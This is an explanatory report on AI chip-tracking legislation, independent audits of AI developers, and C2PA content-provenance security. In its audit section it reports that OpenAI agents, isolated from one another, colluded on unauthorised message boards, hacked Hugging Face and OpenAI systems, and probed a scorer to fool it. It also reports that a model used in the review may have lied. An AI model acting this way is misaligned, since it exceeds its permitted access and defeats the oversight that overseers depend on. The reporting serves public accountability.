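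Nvidia's later conduct makes the account more plausible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and already covers more than 100,000 of the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia has sold. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before the company's chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its chips had reached China.

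Location checks are thus feasible when customers cooperate. It is less clear whether they work against a smuggler who can tamper with the chip directly, and the trade association's doubts are stronger there. The bill's lead sponsors concede that "no tool is foolproof" in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), but they argue that better checks would let American companies sell in more countries with less worry.

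The Chip Security Act has not passed on its own, so its supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In November the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December. His endorsement removed an important obstacle, but Congress still had to settle the final text.

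### China's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

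Nvidia denied the charge on 5 August in a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had none of these and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a hidden control. He distinguished a switch built into the hardware from features such as a phone's remote wipe, which the owner can choose to use. The statement was addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing, since American politicians were proposing mandatory controls.

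The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Neither a proposal for future chips nor the ability to build a switch shows that the H20 contained one. China also had a commercial motive for the accusation, because it wanted its companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Within weeks the authorities were urging Chinese firms to avoid the H20.

But the American proposals were real, and the United States does sometimes track hardware in secret. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing surveillance devices before sending them on. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in the packaging of some AI server shipments, and occasionally in the servers themselves, to catch smugglers. Those trackers were a law-enforcement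 measure aimed at particular shipments and do not support the claim about the H20, but a foreign buyer could still reasonably want more than a denial.

A denial is also very hard to check. Chips of the H20's generation contain about 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia does not give customers the full design or all the firmware source code. The same imbalance in knowledge made some residents unwilling to trust what a utility said about its meters, although in Nvidia's case the sceptics include a government with its own laboratories.

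### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's statement recalled an earlier dispute in which the critics were largely right. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the NSA had designed. The chip would scramble calls to protect them from eavesdroppers, but police with legal authority for a wiretap could decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. To decrypt a call, police would obtain both halves and combine them.

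Civil-liberties groups and cryptographers raised ordinary objections to what the device openly did. The civil-liberties groups objected that the government would hold a spare key to private conversations before it suspected anyone of a crime. The cryptographers objected that the encryption method, Skipjack, was classified, so independent experts could not examine it freely.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part of the Clipper system that let police decrypt calls. Before a call, each Clipper device sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving device checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which took about 42 minutes on average. The other device would then accept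 the call, but the police could not recover the key from the block. Criminals who did this could keep the strong encryption and escape the wiretap, while everyone else remained exposed to it.

The administration described Clipper as voluntary, but critics suspected that it would become mandatory. Files that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained in 1995 supported this suspicion. They included a 1993 briefing document in which the FBI and other agencies concluded that the approach would work only if legislation required government-approved encryption. Congress never passed such a law, few people bought the devices, and the programme was defunct by 1996.

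Location checks are much less intrusive than Clipper. A signed reply to a ping contains no conversation and gives the government no key for decrypting one. Clipper is a useful comparison because of how officials introduced it. They kept the design secret, asked the public to trust the key holders, and called the scheme voluntary while agencies were discussing making it mandatory. An outsider found the fault once he had a device to test. A chip mandate that repeated those choices would give critics sound reasons to oppose it even if no plot existed.

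### From tracking to permission

Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave people reason to fear that location checks will grow into something else. Before the bill existed, he told Reuters that he wanted rules both to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper licence. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* described the plan as a way to disable chips that end up in China. The bill that Foster and his colleagues introduced focused on location, and a person who feared remote shutdown might have concluded that the idea had been dropped.

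Foster revived the idea in November 2026. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A warning in 2025 that tracking was a first step towards requiring permission would have fairly reflected his public statements. It would not have been evidence of a secret plan, since he announced his aims to reporters, and a new bill would need votes from many colleagues who may not share them.

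Expansion could also happen without another vote in Congress, because the March text lets the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms after studying them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of an earlier draft, mentions two possible mechanisms that lawmakers had put off pending such a study, telemetry (readings about how a chip is working) and the throttling of a chip's performance. Telemetry could reveal something about what a chip computes, and throttling is a partial shutdown. Rehman wants the optional government register of exported chips to become compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That may be a good use, but it differs from catching smugglers, and it is easier to defend if lawmakers debate it before anyone collects the data.

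### Safeguards and what they cost

Exempting consumer devices would do the most to keep ordinary households out of the dispute. The draft that CSIS analysed excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data close to where people use them. An exemption needs only careful wording, and it would let officials truthfully tell gamers that nobody is tracking their computers. But it would also create a loophole, because powerful gaming cards can run AI programs, and Chinese workshops have reportedly rebuilt them for use in servers. If smugglers switch to exempt cards, lawmakers will be tempted to narrow the exemption.

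A ban on remote shutdown would mean that no hacker could steal access to a switch and no future president could use one against an ally. But officials who discovered a thousand smuggled chips in China would have no way to disable them. The draft was weaker than a ban because it prohibited only features that disable a chip without due process. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, and if that is true, this safeguard already exists.

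Publishing a chip's design, as the developers of the German tracing app published their code, lets outsiders look for faults and hidden functions. OpenTitan, a security chip with a published design, reached the market in 2024, and Nvidia said when it introduced Fleet Intelligence that it would open the source code of the software customers install. Publication also helps attackers and exposes some of the companies' trade secrets. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so buyers would need independent laboratories to take apart chips chosen at random.

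Cryptography makes it possible in principle to prove a statement about a chip's work without revealing anything else, using a zero-knowledge proof. The owner of a data centre might prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below an agreed size while keeping the data and the model secret. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs of training for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It needed about 15 minutes to produce the proof for a single training step, so proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. The method works, but it was nowhere near practical for the largest models, which have roughly 100,000 times as many parameters.

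Confidential computing is faster and already on sale. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt the data it works on, so that even the owner of the building cannot read it, and can sign a statement about the software it is running. The user has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the Intel and AMD processors that work alongside such chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a smuggler has.

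Location checks need much less cryptography because they involve little information. An independent body could run the timing servers and give the Commerce Department only the serial numbers of chips that failed the check, much as decentralised tracing apps kept lists of contacts off the central server. Engineers could build this with existing tools. Officials would lose data that might help them spot a smuggling network early, and somebody would have to choose and pay a body that both exporters and foreign buyers trust.

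Anything beyond location could require a court order. American police generally need a warrant to read the files that a customer stores with a cloud company, so a legal process already exists. But requiring a warrant slows investigations and offers foreigners little protection. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies can collect the communications of non-Americans abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. A buyer in Jakarta who knows this will not be very reassured by an American court order, but might be reassured by an inspection by their own government.

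Tamper-evident logs would help detect misuse that never reaches a court. Each query about a chip would go into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the chip's owner would receive a copy. Public logs of this kind have helped expose fraudulent web security certificates since 2013. But if every chip owner can see the log, a smuggler can also learn when officials are interested in him. Delaying publication by some months would reduce that problem but leave honest owners uninformed in the meantime. Sacramento's customers learned about the searches of their electricity records after more than a decade, so even a year's delay would be an improvement.

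An expiry date would force lawmakers to defend the measure again after they have seen whether it catches smugglers. It would also make planning less certain for manufacturers, who design chips years ahead, and a smuggler might wait for the law to expire. Legislators can also renew a law out of habit. Congress repeatedly extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the legal basis for the telephone-records programme that Snowden exposed, before letting it lapse in 2020. The equipment can also outlast the law, so the chips would need software that stops answering pings on the expiry date unless their owners choose to keep it running.

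## AI audits

To learn what an AI model can do, or whether its developer keeps its promises, the public needs someone outside the development team to audit it. A location check on the chip running the model doesn't provide this information. Some people suspect that the auditors are censors who want to control what AI tells the public, and others suspect that companies stage the audits to look responsible.

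### What auditors examine, and on whose terms

| Subject | A typical question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Could the model help someone break into a power company? | The model without its usual refusals |
| Behaviour | Does the model deceive users or cheat on tasks? | Records of its actions and written reasoning |
| Safeguards | Would the company notice if the model misbehaved? | Internal documents, monitoring systems, talks with staff |

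Anyone with a subscription can test some of a model's abilities. But companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what the models are able to do. Most of the evidence about behaviour and safeguards is on the developer's computers, so the developer usually decides what an auditor sees.

OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". Its announcement of 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that will work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and cheating. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls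 the wording of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will list the requests that OpenAI refused.

Apollo's six-person team has four months for its audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

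### One audit from contract to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an audit of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had just proposed what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and to judge the developer's planned remedies, which could take weeks or months.

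The agreement METR and OpenAI reached on 29 July was much narrower. It listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out the causes in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

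Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, started work at OpenAI that evening, planning to stay two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

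Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The team checked samples by hand but still relied on a model that was made by the company being audited and had taken part in the incident.

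METR published its report on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted.

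The best evidence for the view that such audits are compromised comes from METR. Its staff were aware that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI also handed over four times as many transcripts as it had first provided, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to appear open to scrutiny. The narrow scope is a more serious problem than the editing, because truthful answers to seven agreed questions do not show whether OpenAI's remedies will work.

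A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Transluce's later agreement is tighter in one respect, because it would keep findings about a research model that OpenAI never intended to release out of the public report. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of such a model.

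### Three dismissals and a smaller promise

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

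Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said managers had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three warned that dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak.

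OpenAI said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The NPR article also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

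OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, and sharing secrets with an auditor can break a rule even when the motive is good. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, but the policy doesn't show what happened here. The fear expressed in the letter that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR has not come true, since METR is one of the four assessors chosen in November. Even so, employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague dismissed may tell the next auditor less.

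The new programme also gives less access than Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he considers the partners credible.

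The White House has made outside audits part of its policy but does not legally require them. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "They're going to be policing each other," President Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract.

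### The charge of censorship

Auditors who check whether a model deceives people have to decide what counts as deception, which is contentious on political subjects. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Vikings and American founding fathers, and Google admitted that its attempt to show a range of people had gone wrong. In July 2025 Trump cited this failure in an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

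The order's supporters reasonably worry that a few companies, which adjust the answers hundreds of millions of people read, can make political choices in the name of safety. But Google's own staff tuned Gemini, and an outside audit might have caught the mistake before the public did. The order also creates the same problem within government, because an official now has to judge whether a model's answers are neutral.

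The US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to block a release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His announcement gave no example of censorship by the institute. That September, the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and counted how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Counting them may be useful, but it is much closer to judging political speech than testing hacking skills is.

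The accusation of censorship had already damaged another group of outside researchers. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory helped set up the Election Integrity Partnership, which looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media platforms. By the partnership's count, the platforms labelled 21 percent of the links it reported, removed 13 percent and left about two thirds alone. The researchers had also collected 22 million tweets for analysis, and many people wrongly claimed that the partnership had censored them all.

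The critics had a serious argument that governments could use a channel like the partnership to get speech removed that the First Amendment forbids them to suppress. Federal cybersecurity officials were in contact with the partnership, and a federally funded organisation passed it complaints from election officials. A later Stanford-led project on COVID-19 vaccines went further, listing "stories of true vaccine side effects" among the material that platforms should know about because it could make people hesitate to get vaccinated. Stanford replied that the platforms alone decided what to remove. In November 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee concluded that the partnership had helped the government censor Americans.

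The courts did not confirm that conclusion. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred officials from working with the Stanford group to suppress speech, but an appeals court struck out that part of his order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), to which Stanford was not a party, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the restrictions on their posts. The majority wrote that many of the judge's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, though the three dissenters thought officials had coerced Facebook.

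By then most of the observatory's staff had left or were leaving, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford said that the founding grants were running out and denied that it was closing the group because of outside pressure. The case gives AI auditors a reason to publish what they measure and to avoid privately asking a company to change particular answers.

### A state tester in Britain

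If the government pays for audits, companies no longer choose the auditor, but the charge of censorship becomes harder to answer. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the country's technology ministry, has tested leading models since 2023. When ministers changed its name from "AI Safety Institute" in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where people with different politics can more easily agree on what counts as a bad result.

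No British law obliges developers to hand over a model before release, so the institute depends on their cooperation, though not on their fees. On the day the government announced the institute's new name, it also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it signed one with OpenAI that July. These agreements give the ministry a reason to stay on good terms with the companies its staff examine, though they do not show that anyone has softened a test result.

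### What finance and aviation do

| Protection | US company accounts | US air accidents | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, through a board committee | Taxpayers | Varies; OpenAI pays Transluce's computing costs but no fee |
| Who vets the examiners? | A public oversight board | The federal government, which employs them | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Who decides on publication? | The law requires it | The investigators | Each contract |
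| Where can staff report problems? | Regulators, with legal protection | A confidential service run by NASA | State and federal authorities, with protection for some staff in California |

Most of the protections in finance followed a disaster. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which hid debts and inflated its profits until it collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work such as consulting, so an auditor who challenged the accounts risked losing both. After regulators began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

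Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect the audit firms. Companies still pay for their own audits. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately pick many risky ones. AI assessors can face conflicts of interest like Andersen's. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

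A trial in India provides better evidence on auditors' pay than the American reforms. In Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several rules at once, so it can't show the effect of pay alone. A chimney is also simpler to audit than an AI model, because two inspectors can agree on what they are measuring.

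Accreditation would let someone other than the audited company decide which auditors are competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from strict rules, but an unqualified auditor hired to meet the White House deadline would not protect anyone.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the rules. The NTSB can demand evidence and publishes its conclusions even if the manufacturer objects. The manufacturer's engineers help collect the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis. The separation matters when the regulator is at fault. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed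 in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the NTSB criticised the assumptions behind the approval.

Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report this way. A similar service would give AI staff someone to report to other than their employer or a journalist, though it could not protect someone who had broken a confidentiality rule for no good reason.

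### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also protects employees responsible for safety when they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not clearly protect them when they talk to an outside assessor such as METR.

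New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, it closely resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Like California's law, it does not require outside audits.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, obliging developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can appoint its own experts to examine a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the risks named in both the Californian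 and European laws, applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publishing some audit results would help people who want to cause harm. If an auditor finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, the most convincing proof is the model's instructions. A flaw that a model finds in hospital software stays dangerous until someone fixes it. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors therefore include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

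But a company can also redact a passage because it is merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell why a paragraph was blacked out. Some of OpenAI's cuts to METR's report protected its intellectual property rather than the public. Keeping the whole report secret and publishing a reassuring summary is a poor solution, because vague reassurance increased conspiracy beliefs in Petersen's vaccine experiments.

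Experts can disagree about what is too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to withhold details of how they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, the board recommended publishing both. If specialists can change their minds within four months, a company with its own reputation at stake should not make such decisions alone.

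Redacted reports work better when they give a reason for each cut, such as public danger or a trade secret, and state whether it affects the conclusions. METR and Apollo have negotiated the right to do part of this. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but won't convince people who distrust OpenAI. Auditors could also publish a hash of the full report when they finish it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word of the text, and it is computed with the kind of function that the tracing apps used. When the full text comes out years later, readers can use the hash to check that nobody rewrote the report, but they can't use it to check whether the original was true.

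Review by opposing parties addresses distrust more directly. A free-speech lawyer who suspects censorship and a safety researcher who suspects a whitewash could both read the full report in confidence, then state publicly whether the published version is fair. Rival parties watch vote counts for the same reason. If both reviewers called the published version fair, their agreement would carry weight because each had a motive to object. But every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and someone acceptable to both camps would have to choose the reviewers. People convinced of a plot may also decide that their own representative has joined it.

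## Content provenance

Audits examine AI models, but most people encounter only the pictures, recordings and texts that the models produce. Content provenance measures let them find out where a file came from and how it changed. The best-known system is Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes its rules for anyone to use for free. Founded in 2021, the coalition includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the system, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

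### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose Lena, a news photographer, takes a picture of a flooded hospital. Her camera records a few statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. It then computes a hash of the picture, a code that would change if anyone altered the file. SHA-256, a hash method that C2PA uses, produces a 64-character code for a picture of any size. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible codes, so in practice nobody can make a second picture with the same one.

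The camera lists the hashes of the picture and of the information it records about the picture, then signs the list with a secret key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate identifies the key's owner, usually the company that made the camera or the software. The signed bundle, called the Content Credential, is stored in the picture file. Each later program adds its own bundle.

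| Step | What enters the record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Lena takes the picture | Camera model, time, hash of the original | Camera maker |
| She crops and brightens it | Both edits, hash of the new version, the earlier record | Software company |
| Her newspaper publishes it | Hash of the published version, both earlier records | Newspaper |

When a reader opens the picture, her program computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It checks the signature with the public key and looks for the issuer of the signer's certificate on a trust list. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, an American privacy group, describes three grades of result. A record is "well-formed" if its layout is correct, "valid" if the hashes and signature match, and "trusted" if the certificate's issuer is also on the list.

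The reader cannot repeat the check on Lena's original picture, because the newspaper's file contains the original's record but not its pixels. The editing program checked the original when Lena opened it and recorded the result, so the reader has to rely on that program. If Lena had cropped the picture with software that does not support Content Credentials, the record would have a gap. The newspaper would implicitly vouch for the crop by signing the final version.

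Screenshots and most uploads to social networks remove the provenance record, usually because nobody designed them to keep it. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and hide a watermark in the picture that links to it, but the World Privacy Forum found that few such repositories exist.

### Records, watermarks and labels

| | What it can tell a viewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
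| Signed record | Device, time, edits, use of AI | Easily lost when people share the file |
| Invisible watermark | A short code, for example which AI system made the file | Holds little information, and people can remove or imitate it |
| Visible label | That AI made or changed the content | Viewers may take it as a verdict on whether the content is true |

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining signed records with watermarks, because a watermark may survive a screenshot and lead back to the fuller record. Sources differ on how durable watermarks are. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of an AI labelling bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the technology as "in its infancy" and warns that someone can put an AI watermark on a genuine picture to discredit it.

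A valid signature is meant to show that the protected content has not changed since a particular signer signed it. It does not show that a photographed hospital is in the town named in the caption, or that nobody staged the scene. A propagandist can sign a misleading video with a valid certificate, and the record will correctly identify the signer. An AI-generated drawing can also illustrate a true article. C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone cannot tell a viewer whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

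### The 2026 security analysis

Even the system's narrower promise is in doubt. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which presents what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the system, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specifications do not reliably detect tampering with the record or with the protected parts of a file. Someone could change dates, and in some cases locations, without being detected. Certified checking programs also gave contradictory results. Months after Nikon withdrew a camera's certificate following a demonstration in which the camera signed an AI image, one program still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid.

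A picture from an Arizona election office passed a provenance check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American election officials must keep federal election records for 22 months, so this record became unverifiable within that period.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. One of them works for the National Security Agency, and Krawetz has developed a rival method, so some readers will want confirmation from others. But outsiders can easily check the contradictory verdicts. The team faults the way the specifications use cryptography, not the underlying cryptography itself, and the coalition has adopted some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

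Certification has not solved the problem. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes the coalition's programme as verifying that products follow the specification, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on companies' self-reporting and does not examine their source code.

Two of the weaknesses came from attempts to protect privacy. The specifications allow certain parts of a file to stay outside the signature's protection so that people can remove a location later. They also make it optional to check whether an issuer has withdrawn a certificate, because a query to an online service can reveal what someone is looking at. Privacy and security conflict less here than the specifications imply. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a program could instead download the whole list of withdrawn certificates and search it privately. The decentralised tracing apps protected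 their users in the same way.

### Witnesses, trust lists and unsigned files

A nurse who films police beating a protester may want people to believe the video without learning who she is. According to the World Privacy Forum, a provenance record can contain the exact location, time and device model. Every company that handles the file is meant to be able to read the whole record except for redacted parts, while ordinary viewers see only a summary. An election expert who tested the system told the group's researchers that wider adoption increases "the threat of persecution through metadata". *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, examines such dangers through scenarios involving journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers.

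C2PA answers that a record does not have to name anyone. Early versions of its specification included statements about "identified humans", but version 2.0 removed them in January 2024. A month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over the work on identity. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes a signed statement that a person or organisation can attach to a file, independent of the camera's or software's signature. The statement is optional, so the nurse can leave it out and a newspaper that wants credit can include it. But the record can still identify her without her name if it shows that the video was filmed from the window of her flat.

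Optional identification could also become compulsory. C2PA's study of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, considers countries that issue a digital certificate to every citizen. If a law there attached journalists' identities to their work, the certificates could be used to "enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists". The coalition cannot prevent this, because its rules let others add new kinds of statements. As with Sacramento's electricity records, officials could later find a use for the data that they had not planned.

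C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so whoever runs the trust list has considerable influence over which sources readers believe. C2PA points out that small organisations can use the standard free of charge, but this does not address who controls the list. An exiled newspaper could produce a flawless record and still not be graded "trusted" because its certificate issuer is not on the list.

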